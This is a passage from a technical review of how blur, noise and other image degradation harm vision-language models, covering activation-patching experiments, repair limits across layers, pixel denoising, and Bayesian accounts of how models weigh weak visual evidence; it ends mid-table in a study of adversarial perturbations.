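The damage might still enter through a single component of the encoder. Each encoder layer, or block, contains an attention module, which mixes information between patches, and an MLP, which processes each patch separately. Piórczyński and colleagues used activation patching to replace the output of one such module at a time with its output for the clean photo. They then measured how much of the lost answer margin this restored. The answer margin is the score of the correct option minus the average score of the wrong ones.

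No single module restored more than about half of the margin, with one exception in Ovis2-4B. The location of the useful modules varied by model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, repairing the first MLP helped a lot with blur and digital corruptions, and repairing attention modules in the middle and at the end of the encoder helped with most kinds of corruption. Ovis2-4B had many helpful modules. In InternVL3-2B, the benefit was divided into small amounts across many modules, and repairing an early module alone could do harm.

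The exception was the last MLP in Ovis2-4B's encoder, where a repair seemed to restore almost everything. But this MLP's output makes up most of the final feature vector, so replacing it is close to replacing the whole vector. Repairing any other module restores less, partly because of the encoder's design. Each module adds its output to a running vector for the image patch, so damage already in that vector bypasses the repaired module and reaches the next one.

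The damage was also spread across many patches. When the researchers chose patches at random, they needed about a third of them to restore half of the accuracy lost to Gaussian noise, but Bhutani and colleagues needed far fewer when they ranked the tokens first.

### A different reader or a different question

The probe and the question-answering test require different information, so the contrast between their results is weaker evidence than it seems that the language model fails to benefit because it reads individual tokens. The probe must distinguish an open road from a residential street, and evidence for that is all over the photo. RealWorldQA, which the company xAI built to test spatial understanding, according to The Decoder, contains specific questions about scenes photographed from vehicles and elsewhere. The answer may depend on a few patches showing a distant sign.

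Degradation often removes such details first. In an example from *SnapBench* (2026), a test of searching for items with a photo, heavy JPEG compression erased the fine label details on a medicine box, and the search returned a different box from the same brand family. *MMDT* (2025) found a similar difference between tasks when it tested GPT-4o. Zoom blur lowered the model's accuracy at identifying objects from 85% to 65% and its accuracy at counting them from 47.5% to 12.5%. Each score seems to come from only about 40 questions, but pixelation also hurt counting more than identification.

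So the correction might have restored information about the scene type but not the details, for both the probe and the language model. Piórczyński and colleagues could check this by asking the language model which of the five scene types each image shows. If its accuracy fell under degradation and returned after the correction, the type of question would explain much of the contrast. They could also train probes on individual tokens to read the details that RealWorldQA asks about. If the correction restored the accuracy of those probes but not of the written answers, the language model would be the likelier cause.

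The tests also used different corrections. For the probe, the researchers matched the statistics of the averaged tokens, and for the language model they matched those of the tokens themselves. Averaging the corrected tokens would give pooled features with the right mean, but their spread might differ from that of the features the probe received. Running the scene probe on these averages would show whether the correction that failed to help the language model had made the scene readable.

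The scene labels are another reason for doubt, because they came from clustering the same pooled features that the probe reads, and the clustering included the test photos. Piórczyński and colleagues accept that this inflates the probe's accuracy, but they argue that accuracy would still fall and recover without it. They are probably right, since the improvement is large and consistent, but the size of the recovery is less certain. Clustering picks out groups that are far apart in the pooled features, and such broad differences are likely to survive degradation and become readable again once the mean and spread are corrected. The probe's accuracy might recover less on labels that people assign by looking at the photos, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

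### Changing the reader instead

If repaired features don't suit the rest of the assistant, retraining the part that receives them may help more than repairing them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*. They attached one vision encoder, DINOv3, to the language side of four existing assistants through new connectors, and trained a separate network to turn degraded features back into clean ones. They measured accuracy on nine benchmarks with a mixture of clean and degraded images.

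Inserting the repair network in front of a fixed connector sometimes raised scores but often lowered them. Retraining the connector on the repaired features then raised scores in 33 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. But retraining it on the unrepaired features worked at least as well in 26 of the 36. LLaVA-1.5, for example, scored 59.0% on GQA originally, 58.8% with repair alone, and 59.7% with a retrained connector, whether or not the features were repaired.

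The repair itself was poor, so these results give Piórczyński and colleagues less independent support than they appear to. On a sample of GQA images, it made the features worse, lowering their average cosine similarity to their clean versions from 0.988 to 0.894. Another version, trained on a broader set of photos, improved the similarity very slightly on a different dataset, from 0.9829 to 0.9836, and its effects on answers were also mixed. Neither version can show what a good repair would achieve. The benefit of retraining wasn't specific to degradation either, because extra training on clean images alone produced more than half of the improvement on GQA.

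In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) got larger gains by changing how the language model learns. During training, they added noise to some image tokens, hid others, and made the model reconstruct the encoder's clean features at those positions. In LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder stayed frozen, this reduced the drop in GQA score under heavy blur from 5.5 to 3.8 points. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the photo, the drop barely changed, from 21.3 to 20.2 points. The language model apparently learned to handle damaged tokens better in questions about objects and their relations, but improved little at reading blurred text.

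A correction can also be different for each photo. In *ClipTTT*, Nath, Das and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5 write several captions for a degraded photo and used CLIP to choose the one that best matched the photo. They then briefly trained the language model on that caption before asking for the final one. Across the 15 corruptions, the share of captions that mentioned objects not in the photo fell from 55.6% to 47.9%. But much of the improvement may have nothing to do with repairing degraded features, because the share fell by 8.8 points for the brightness corruption, which usually does little damage.

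### How far the encoder is to blame

In the interpolation test, the language model and the questions stayed the same, and returning the tokens to their clean values restored accuracy. The lost answers therefore depended on changes in the encoder's output, which mostly differed from token to token. This is good evidence against one simple explanation that blames the language model, namely that the encoder's output is nearly intact and the language model misreads it because of a uniform shift.

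Failure to recover the answer with repaired features isn't yet evidence that the encoder destroyed the details. Severity-5 noise may already have erased some of them from the pixels, and others may still be in the tokens in a form that the language model can't read. The size of the residual can't distinguish these cases because it measures how far the tokens moved, not whether the movement can be undone.

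A better test would be a network that restores each token using all the other tokens of the degraded photo. If the assistant answered correctly again with the restored tokens, the encoder would have kept the evidence in an unfamiliar form, provided that the network hadn't just filled in likely details. If restoration failed on photos where people could still see the answer, the case against the encoder would be much stronger. The recovered scene probe can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it may correctly identify an urban intersection from its pooled feature even when no token still shows whether the traffic light is red.

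## Replacing degraded image tokens with clean ones

Most of the repairs described so far estimated each token's clean value, often poorly. Activation patching avoids this by copying the true values from a run on the clean photo. Bhutani and colleagues used it to measure how many clean image tokens are needed to recover an answer lost to degradation, and how late in the model they still help.

### One question, step by step

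Suppose LLaVA-1.5 has to choose between badminton, tennis, squash and volleyball for the photo of the woman with the racket.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the sharp photo and answers "badminton". The researcher picks a point in the model, such as one layer of the encoder, and saves the vectors for all 576 patches there.
2. In the degraded run, the model receives the blurred photo with the same question and answers "tennis".
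3. In the patched run, the model receives the blurred photo again, but at the chosen point the researcher overwrites some of the vectors with the saved ones. The rest of the model then runs as usual.
4. If the patched run produces "badminton", the clean values of those tokens were enough to repair the answer.

If $S$ is the set of tokens to restore, and $h_i^c$ and $h_i^d$ are the clean and degraded vectors for token $i$, the patched run continues from

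$$\tilde h_i=\begin{cases}h_i^c & \text{if } i\in S,\\ h_i^d & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that a successful repair doesn't show that the restored values were necessary, since restoring other tokens might have worked equally well. It also doesn't show where the damage began, because a value saved late in a network already reflects the clean values before it. To test necessity, researchers do the reverse, copying degraded values into a clean run and checking whether the answer becomes wrong.

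### Why restoring every token can't assign blame

Replacing all the image tokens at the language model's input with clean ones must restore the clean answer, as full interpolation did, because the language model then receives the same input as it would from the clean photo.

Replacing every degraded image token with its clean version restores the correct answer whether the encoder or the language model is at fault. This works if blur makes the encoder lose the shuttlecock, if the encoder keeps the shuttlecock in a form the language model never learned to use, or if the tokens hardly change but the language model is too sensitive to the small difference.

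The result is still useful as a check that the patching code works. Piórczyński and colleagues replaced the whole output of an encoder layer and got the clean scores back exactly in every run. Bhutani and colleagues trusted other patches only after a full patch had reproduced the clean answer.

Replacing tokens may not work the same way in models that don't receive the image as part of the prompt. Llama-3.2-Vision receives it through dedicated cross-attention layers, according to *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026). If a researcher replaced the values in its prompt at one layer with those from the clean image, a later cross-attention layer could bring in degraded features again, so the model might not give the answer it gives for the clean image. The researcher would have to replace the encoder's output instead.

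A partial patch is more informative than a full one because its result is not guaranteed. If replacing a few tokens with clean ones restores the correct answer, the remaining degraded tokens did not prevent the language model from answering correctly. If replacing all the tokens no longer helps beyond a certain layer, the language model has already extracted the image information it uses by that layer. The single-module patches and the interpolation in the previous section were also partial in this sense.

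### Twelve to 23 tokens

To make the degradation about equally harmful in every test, Bhutani and colleagues tried the four strongest of eight severities on 200 questions for each model, benchmark and type of degradation. They chose the mildest severity that lowered accuracy by 15 points, or the strongest if none did. They then kept only the images that the model got right when clean and wrong when degraded. In the main experiment with blur, noise and low light, this left 61 to 85 of the 149 MMBench images for each model.

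This selection makes sense for studying repair, but it leaves out every question the model answered correctly despite the damage. The results therefore can't show how often a language model answers correctly from degraded tokens without repair.

To choose which tokens to restore, the researchers estimated how much each one would help:

$$r_i=(h_i^c-h_i^d)\cdot\nabla_{h_i^d}\log p(a_c\mid x_d,q).$$

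The first factor is the change that restoring token $i$ would make to its vector. The second is the gradient, which measures how strongly each number in that vector affects the log-probability of $a_c$ when the model is given the degraded photo $x_d$ and the question $q$. Here $a_c$ is the answer the model gave for the clean photo. If restoring a token would raise one of its numbers by 0.2 and lower another by 0.1, and the gradients for these numbers are 3 and 1, then $r_i=0.6-0.1=0.5$, which predicts that the clean answer would become about 1.65 times as likely. The prediction is approximate because gradients are accurate only for small changes, but it doesn't require a separate patched run for each token.

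The researchers restored the highest-ranked tokens first and counted how many they needed to recover half of the answers that a full patch recovers. This experiment added JPEG compression and downsampling to the three degradations. The table gives the counts inside the encoder for the four models tested that have one. The patch totals for the two Qwen models are medians calculated from the number of tokens after merging.

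| | Patches | Ranked by predicted help | Ranked by amount of change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 14.6 | 199.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | About 528 | 12.2 | Not reached | 150.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1,024 | 13.4 | 99.4 | 199.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | About 280 | 22.6 | 89.6 | 89.4 |

So it takes roughly four to fifteen times as many random tokens to match the effect of 12 to 23 well-chosen ones. "Half" here refers to the share of answers recovered, not to half of the visual evidence in each photo. Across all image and degradation combinations, including those with nothing to repair, a full patch corrected 14–20% and patching only the top 16 tokens corrected 4–8%.

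The counts drop further after the connector, to 3.6 for Qwen2-VL, 3.5 for InternVL3.5 and 5.4 for Qwen3.5. Most of this drop probably occurs because these models merge four patches into one token. Dividing the encoder counts by four gives 3.1, 3.4 and 5.7. LLaVA doesn't merge patches, and its count only falls from 14.6 to 11.2.

The ranking requires the clean photo and the clean answer, so it can't be used to repair photos in practice. It may also make the evidence look more concentrated than it is, because it selects the changes that push the model towards the right answer. To check this, Bhutani and colleagues instead ranked tokens by how much they lowered the wrong answer, and found similar counts of 13 to 26. But with only four options, lowering the wrong answer often raises the right one, so the two rankings aren't very different. A stricter check would use the same method to push the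 model towards an arbitrary wrong option. If 15 clean tokens could do that equally well, we could infer little about where the evidence is from their success with the right answer.

### Damage everywhere, but a few tokens matter most

These results seem to conflict with those of Piórczyński and colleagues, who had to restore about a third of all patches to recover half the accuracy lost to noise. They concluded that the damage is not confined to a small part of the features.

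The conflict mostly disappears when we compare only the results for randomly chosen tokens. Bhutani and colleagues' counts for these tokens amount to between 20% and 32% of the patches, close to a third. The remaining gap is unsurprising because the studies used different models and degradations. One study also measured how much accuracy recovered over all questions, while the other included only questions whose answers needed repair.

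Piórczyński and colleagues tried choosing patches by the size of their clean values or by how much those values vary between photos, but neither method beat random choice. Bhutani and colleagues also got poor results from ranking patches by the size of their clean values. Unlike the gradient, neither criterion depends on the question.

How much a token has changed is no better a guide to whether restoring it will help. In LLaVA, recovering half of the answers took 199 tokens when the most altered tokens were restored first, compared with 127 when tokens were chosen at random. Ranking tokens by gradient size alone took only 25, and for both Qwen models it beat the full formula. So a token's usefulness depends mainly on how much the answer relies on it, rather than how badly the degradation altered it.

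Damage can be spread across many tokens even when restoring a few has a large effect. Suppose each restored token independently adds some support for the right answer, and the answer returns once the total is high enough. Under this assumption, the best 15 tokens in LLaVA provide about as much support as 127 random ones. The random set contains 22% of all the tokens, so on average it provides 22% of the available support. The best 15 therefore also provide about 22%, although they are only 2.6% of the tokens. Each gives more than eight times the average, but the other 561 still provide over three quarters of the total. Real tokens don't contribute independently, so these figures are only illustrative.

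The encoder mixes information between patches, so a clean token can carry information from outside its own patch, and 15 clean tokens can carry information from all over the sharp image. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested whether the most influential tokens lie on the object a phrase describes. They restored tokens one at a time in CLIP and measured how much each improved the match between a noisy photo and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". The improvement had almost no correlation (0.062) with how much the token overlapped the object. The correlation was similarly low in larger models.

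Their measure of overlap can be misleading for small patches, though. It is the area shared by the patch and the box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover, so a patch entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. One token they cite as influential with little overlap scored 0.049, so it could lie wholly within the object. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence that useful information ends up outside the object.

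### When clean tokens arrive too late

Inside the language model, the tokens for the question and the answer options take in information from the image tokens layer by layer. If the image tokens come from the blurred photo, the text tokens take in misleading information, so replacing the image tokens with clean ones helps only if it happens at an early enough layer.

Bhutani and colleagues restored all the image tokens at one layer at a time. Let $R(\ell)$ be the share of lost answers that return after restoration at layer $\ell$, and $R(\text{in})$ the share that return after restoration at the connector's input. The repair limit is the first layer at which

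$$\frac{R(\ell)}{R(\text{in})}<\frac12.$$

The researchers estimated it between layers, which is why it isn't a whole number. The table gives the limits on MMBench.

| | Language-model layers | Repair limit | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Idefics3 | 32 | 10.6 | 33% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 40 | 15.6 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 13.0 | 40% |
| InternVL3.5 | 36 | 17.4 | 48% |
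| Qwen2-VL | 28 | 14.1 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 26.4 | 55% |

At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens brought back 92–100% of the answers, while restoring the text tokens brought back 1–3%. At the last layer tested, restoring the image tokens brought back 0–2%, and restoring the text tokens brought back 99–100%. Between these layers, the information that determined the answer had moved from the image tokens to the text tokens. Probes could still read much of the relevant information from the image tokens after that, but it no longer affected the answer.

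Any model of this kind must have a repair limit, because it produces its answer from the vector of the last text token, and changing the image tokens after the final layer can't affect that vector. So the only finding is the depth of the limit.

The change is gradual. Over a span ranging from 1.3 layers in LLaVA to 4.4 in Gemma, copying either the clean image tokens or the clean text tokens into a degraded run is enough to restore the answer. Copying degraded image tokens into a clean run at these layers usually doesn't break the answer, so that test alone might wrongly suggest that the image tokens no longer matter.

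The type of degradation makes little difference to the limit. Within any one model, the limits for blur, noise and low light differed by at most 1.44 layers on MMBench and 1.10 on GQA. This would be expected if the limit depends mainly on when the language model transfers information from image to text, because the researchers insert the same clean tokens for a given photo whether it was blurred or darkened.

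A test without any degraded photos supports this explanation. Bhutani and colleagues replaced the image tokens at each layer of clean runs with those of a plain grey picture. For each model, they found the layer from which at least half of the image-dependent answers survived the replacement. They then predicted each model's repair limit by adding the average gap between this layer and the limit in the other six models. The predictions were off by 1.53 layers on average, compared with 3.65 layers when assuming that every model has its limit at the same relative depth.

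The limit may still move when the damage is much milder or harsher, since all the conditions were designed to cause the same loss of accuracy. It is also unclear whether the limit holds for real photographs. In the grey-picture test on 543 photos taken in poor light, the answers stopped depending on the image tokens 2.3 to 2.6 layers earlier than in the clean-photo test. These photos have no clean versions to copy from, and they came with a different task, so the darkness may not have caused the shift.

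The limits were also measured on multiple-choice questions. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the route visual information takes through the model depends on the question. They swapped token values between photos with different correct answers in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model had to name an object without a list of options, changing the image tokens affected the answer throughout the network, while changing the text tokens before the last one had no effect at any layer. When the prompt listed the options, changing those text tokens did affect the answer. For questions about where one object is relative to another, the text tokens mattered with or without listed options. So clean image tokens might still repair the answer to "What sport is this?" at a depth where they can no longer repair the answer to the multiple-choice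 version.

Damaging an image can even change the route a model uses to identify objects. Salazar and colleagues replaced the photo with random noise and inserted text-token values from a run with the real photo. The model then named objects correctly 82% of the time on natural photos, although it normally gets their identity from the image tokens. A patching experiment on a badly degraded image may therefore reveal a backup route instead of the usual one.

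### A model without an encoder

Gemma 4 12B is a useful comparison because it has no vision encoder that could cause its failures. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model cuts the image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and converts each with a single matrix multiplication, which takes 35 million parameters instead of the 550 million in the larger Gemma models' encoder. It then adds the square's position and passes the result to the language model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* states that this lets the language model "take over visual processing".

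At the input, the squares have not yet exchanged information, so replacing a degraded token there has exactly the same effect as pasting one sharp square into the degraded photo. Recovering half of Gemma's repairable answers this way took 74 well-chosen squares out of 280, or about 106 random ones. At the first point inside the language model where repair worked well, it took only 22 well-chosen tokens or 53 random ones.

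Part of the improvement may come from a more accurate ranking, since fewer layers remain between that point and the answer. But a better ranking can't explain why the random count halved. The early layers probably spread information between image tokens, as an encoder would, so each clean token contains information about more of the image. Bhutani and colleagues suggest that these layers do part of the encoder's job, though they acknowledge that they can't establish this from one model.

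Gemma has the latest repair limit on MMBench, as one might expect if the language model has to do this visual work before it can pass the answer to the text tokens. But on GQA its limit comes about four layers earlier, at layer 22.4. That is 47% of the way through the network, slightly earlier than the limit on the same questions for Qwen2-VL, which has an encoder. The other six models' limits differed by less than 1.5 layers between the two benchmarks. Gemma's late limit on MMBench may therefore have more to do with those questions than with the missing encoder.

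### Cleaning the pixels instead

All of these patches use a clean photo that a deployed assistant wouldn't have. To find out how much they could recover from the noisy photo alone, Bhutani and colleagues cleaned it with Restormer, a network for removing noise, blur and rain from images (Zamir, Arora and colleagues, *Restormer*, 2022). They used a version that removes Gaussian noise of unknown strength, and gave the cleaned photos to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL.

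Restormer corrected 56.5% of LLaVA's errors (26 of 46 images) and 70.1% of Qwen2-VL's (47 of 67), counting only errors that a full patch with true clean values could repair. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42–70% for LLaVA and 58–80% for Qwen2-VL.

The encoder and the language model were the same before and after the cleaning, and Restormer was never given the original photo. For the corrected images, the noisy pixels and Restormer's learned knowledge of what pictures look like were therefore often enough to get the right answer. This rules out the simplest explanation for the assistant's errors, that the noise had destroyed all the useful information. Restormer may have filled in some details from its training instead of recovering them, but a better encoder could use the same kind of knowledge.

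In the other images, the noise may have erased the answer, or Restormer may have smoothed away a faint detail that another method could have recovered. The test covers only Gaussian noise, which this version of Restormer was trained to remove, so the figures for blur or darkness could be much lower.

The count probably makes Restormer look somewhat better than it is, because it includes only images that the model got wrong with a particular pattern of noise. If some of those answers were close calls, almost any change to the pixels could have reversed them. Testing the same images with a new pattern of equally strong noise would show how many answers become correct without any cleaning. The count also leaves out answers that were right on the noisy photo and that cleaning might make wrong.

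Even a perfect version of this test wouldn't show whether the encoder lost the evidence or the language model failed to use it. Cleaner pixels make the image easier to encode and also produce tokens more familiar to the language model, and either effect could explain the corrected answers. Comparing Restormer, which restores pixels, with a network that restores the degraded tokens could help separate these explanations. If the token restorer corrected far fewer answers despite being equally well trained, the evidence was more likely lost in the encoder.

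## When the language model makes up for damaged features

Restormer corrected many answers by cleaning the noisy pixels before they reached the encoder. A language model might do something similar later, by combining weak image tokens with world knowledge from its training. This counts as compensation if the model answers more questions about degraded images correctly than it would from its prior alone, as measured by the blind baseline.

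In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), seven models fell to near chance on three benchmarks when they received no image, but most stayed well above chance when the researchers mixed the image with random noise. Those models were evidently still getting information from the noisy images. The language model may have made up for damaged features, or the noise may have left enough of the image for the encoder to work almost normally.

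An answer that stays the same under blur is also weak evidence of where the answer came from. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. The strongest blur lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy was still 93.3% on the questions whose answers never changed. Those answers were necessarily as accurate as they had been on the clear photos. Some may have come from the language model's prior, and others from objects large enough to recognise through the blur.

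Sometimes shrinking an image removes most of the damage before it reaches the encoder, and the result can easily be mistaken for compensation by the language model. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested three models that shrink every photo to 336 or 224 pixels. Blurring the full-size photos barely affected how much these models relied on the image, because the shrinking removed most of the blur. Blurring the photos after shrinking them had a clear effect on all three models.

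### Weighing a weak picture against the odds

Suppose seven out of ten photos in a collection show tennis and three show badminton. Before looking at a photo, a rational reader puts the odds at 7 to 3 in favour of tennis. Bayes' rule then multiplies these odds by the strength of the visual evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{badminton}\mid\text{photo})}{P(\text{tennis}\mid\text{photo})}=\frac{P(\text{badminton})}{P(\text{tennis})}\times\frac{P(\text{photo}\mid\text{badminton})}{P(\text{photo}\mid\text{tennis})}.$$

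If a clear photo favours badminton over tennis by 20 to 1, the prior odds of 3/7 become $3/7\times20\approx8.6$, so the probability of badminton is 0.90. If blur weakens the evidence to 1.5 to 1, the odds are $3/7\times1.5\approx0.64$ and the probability is 0.39, so a rational reader answers "tennis". If the photo does show badminton, that answer is wrong, even though the reader used all the evidence correctly.

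A probe might well detect weak evidence of badminton in this photo's tokens. Under the definitions given earlier, the error would then be a utilisation failure and would seem to be the language model's fault, even though a language model that answered "badminton" on such weak evidence would make more errors overall.

Always answering "tennis" without looking at the photos scores 70% on this collection, but zero on a test made up only of badminton photos. If the evidence in every blurred photo were only 1.5 to 1, the rational reader would also answer "tennis" every time and score 70%. That is no better than answering blind, so even perfect reasoning would not compensate for the blur.

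The language model can compensate when some photos keep more evidence than others. Suppose half of the photos still carry evidence of 20 to 1, which points to the right sport 20 times out of 21. The other half carry evidence of 1.5 to 1, which points to the right sport 60% of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three ways of answering.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | All photos |
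|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Photo only | 95.2 | 60.0 | 77.6 |
| Both, by Bayes' rule | 95.2 | 70.0 | 82.6 |

The extra 5 points over using the photo alone come from recognising which photos are too weak to rely on. A language model can gain them only if it can detect how reliable its image tokens are and its prior matches the questions people ask.

### Blurred photos against scrambled text

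In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested whether models shift towards the more reliable source of evidence. They gave each model a question, a photo and a short passage that supported a different answer. A photo might show a blue sky while the passage described it as overcast and grey. They used six levels of blur, up to a width of 32 pixels, and six levels of text noise, which replaced from none to all of the words in the passage. Combining these gave 36 conditions for each of 2,765 questions about documents, everyday photos and real-world scenes.

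The four models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Blurring the photo moved all of them towards the passage's answer, and scrambling the passage moved them towards the photo's. The shift was usually gradual, but on documents a blur of only 2 pixels switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, presumably because a little blur makes small print illegible.

To find out how the models combine the two sources, the researchers measured each model's preference as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, which gives

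$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model's preference without either source, $e_T$ is how far the passage alone moves that preference, and $e_V$ is how far the photo alone moves it. In the badminton example, $\pi_0$ would be $\ln(3/7)\approx-0.85$ and the clear photo would contribute $\ln 20\approx3.0$. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are both 1 for an ideal reader of independent sources.

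Barua and colleagues estimated the weights from conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both sources degraded. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows the more confident source explained only 45–61%, so the models seem to blend the evidence. The same weights worked almost as well for photos with blacked-out areas and passages that supported their answer less directly.

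The models are not ideal readers, however. With both weights fixed at 1, the formula explained only 48–72%. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the text between 0.53 and 0.68 times the weight of the image, depending on the questions and the method of fitting. Qwen2.5-VL-3B mostly favoured the text, and Gemma3-4B was close to even. A model that gives the image more weight can still follow the text if the text has a large enough effect on its own. On real-world scenes, the passages moved Qwen3.5-4B 2.9 times as far as the photos did when each was shown alone. After accounting for the model's preference for images, the text still contributed 1.9 times as much as the photos.

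These results measure how much the model relies on the passages, which is different from whether the language model compensates for a damaged image. The study counted neither answer as correct, and the passages contradicted the original correct answers, so a model that relied on them more when the photo was blurred would have got more of the original questions wrong. The measure of visual evidence also comes from the whole model's preference when given only the photo, so it can't separate the encoder's losses from the language model's.

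A supplied passage also differs from the language model's own prior. Vankadaru and DuTell tested the prior with pictures of unlikely things, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Ten of eleven open models answered from the image rather than the prior more often when the image was clearer and when the prior was weaker, and the two effects added up in log-odds roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The strongest blur lowered the rate of image-based answers by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong. Restoring only the unexpected object in a blurred picture raised the rate by 10 to 35 points.

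These averages predict individual answers poorly, because clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation between items. The prior was also wrong in every case, by design, so relying on it could only do harm. A fair test of whether the language model can make up for damaged features would also need pictures that match the prior, in realistic proportions.

There is some evidence that models trust images less than they should. The experiments in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gave six models a visual and a verbal cue to the same quantity, with a slight disagreement between them. If the estimates from the two cues scatter with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_T$, the ideal weight on the image is

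$$w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_T^2}.$$

If estimates from an image scatter twice as widely as estimates from the text, the ideal weight for the image is 0.2. All six models gave the image more weight when the ideal weight was higher, but their average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal values ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), an earlier test of nine models, also found that capable models often adapt as Bayes' rule would suggest, although high accuracy did not guarantee robustness.

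### Better image features inside the language model

The language model can compensate for damaged features by weighing evidence sensibly or by processing the image tokens further. Further processing can't add information about the picture, but it can make faint or scattered evidence easier to use.

In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) looked for this in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. They took the image tokens' value vectors, the numbers that later tokens copy when they attend to the image, and used them directly for six visual tasks. The table compares the best value vectors with the connector's output and with SigLIP, the encoder before multimodal training. Higher scores are better.

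| Task | Connector's output | Best in language model | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Find a shared object in several photos | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outline a named kind of object | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outline an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match points between two photos | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

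The language model improved on the connector's output in all six tasks. But the middle column reports its best result across every layer and attention head, while the connector has only one result, so part of the smaller gains may come from choosing the best of many results. The original SigLIP also beat the connector's output on every task and the language model on three, so some of the improvement may be a recovery of what the encoder lost during multimodal training.

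Text placed before the image also helped, because image tokens can draw on words that precede them. When Liu and colleagues told the model that a photo showed a highway at night, its score for outlining objects rose from 63.4 to 68.2. On city streets by day, a correct description added only 0.7 points. An incorrect description of the night scenes lowered the score slightly, to 62.1. Future work could test whether "this photo was taken in fog" helps similarly.

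In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the features by stopping the patches that show part of an animal, such as a cat's ear, from exchanging information with the rest of the image. They checked how highly the language model's output step ranked the word "ear" for those patches. Blocking the exchange in both the encoder and the language model made the parts much harder to identify. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 recovered most of the loss, and smaller models recovered less.

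When the block covered only the last six of the encoder's 24 layers, the larger model recovered almost completely. Blocking the last 18 did about as much harm as blocking all 24. These results seem to suggest that the middle layers do essential work that the language model can't replace. Takishita and colleagues conclude that the first six layers do this work, but then blocking those six as well should have made things worse.

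This is good evidence that a language model can take over some of the encoder's mixing of information between patches. But this kind of damage is relatively easy to make up for, because the patches of the ear stay sharp and the rest of the cat is still available in the other tokens. Fog or heavy blur weakens all the tokens at once.

The spatial task in the study by Chandhok and colleagues involves judging the relative positions of two objects in artificially generated scenes. At first, the results look like an even clearer case of compensation. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and chance is 25%.

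| | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.5 | 49.0 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 |

LLaVA-1.5's answers scored 12 to 25 points higher than the probes. Guessing can't explain this, because Vicuna scored only 25.6% without the images. Chandhok and colleagues credit the training data, since about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern spatial arrangement, which may be why the language model reads positions well. But the probes used pooled features, which preserve location poorly, so a probe that kept the tokens separate might have matched the written answers. LLaVA-NeXT's answers were much worse than LLaVA-1.5's even though its probes scored about the same, so the advantage depends on the particular language model and its training.

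Liu et al. and Chandhok et al. both used clean images for these tests. They found that a language model can get more information out of image tokens than a simple measurement suggests, but they didn't test whether this holds for blurred photos.

### A claim that the language model decides

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, argue that the language model largely determines whether a disturbed image changes the answer. They made small, calculated changes to 200 photos to try to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe an object that wasn't there. One stage targeted the encoder alone, and another targeted the whole model.

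They then ranked all 152,064 entries in the model's vocabulary by how strongly its internal values favoured each one, and tracked the rank of the absent object's name. A negative shift in the table means the disturbance moved this name closer to the top.

| | Photos | Shift after the connector | Shift at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder stage succeeded, model named the object | 38 | −5,724 | −3,754 |
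| Encoder stage succeeded, model didn't name it | 9 | −2,274 | −3,232 |
| Encoder stage failed | 153 | −3,619 | +1,580 |

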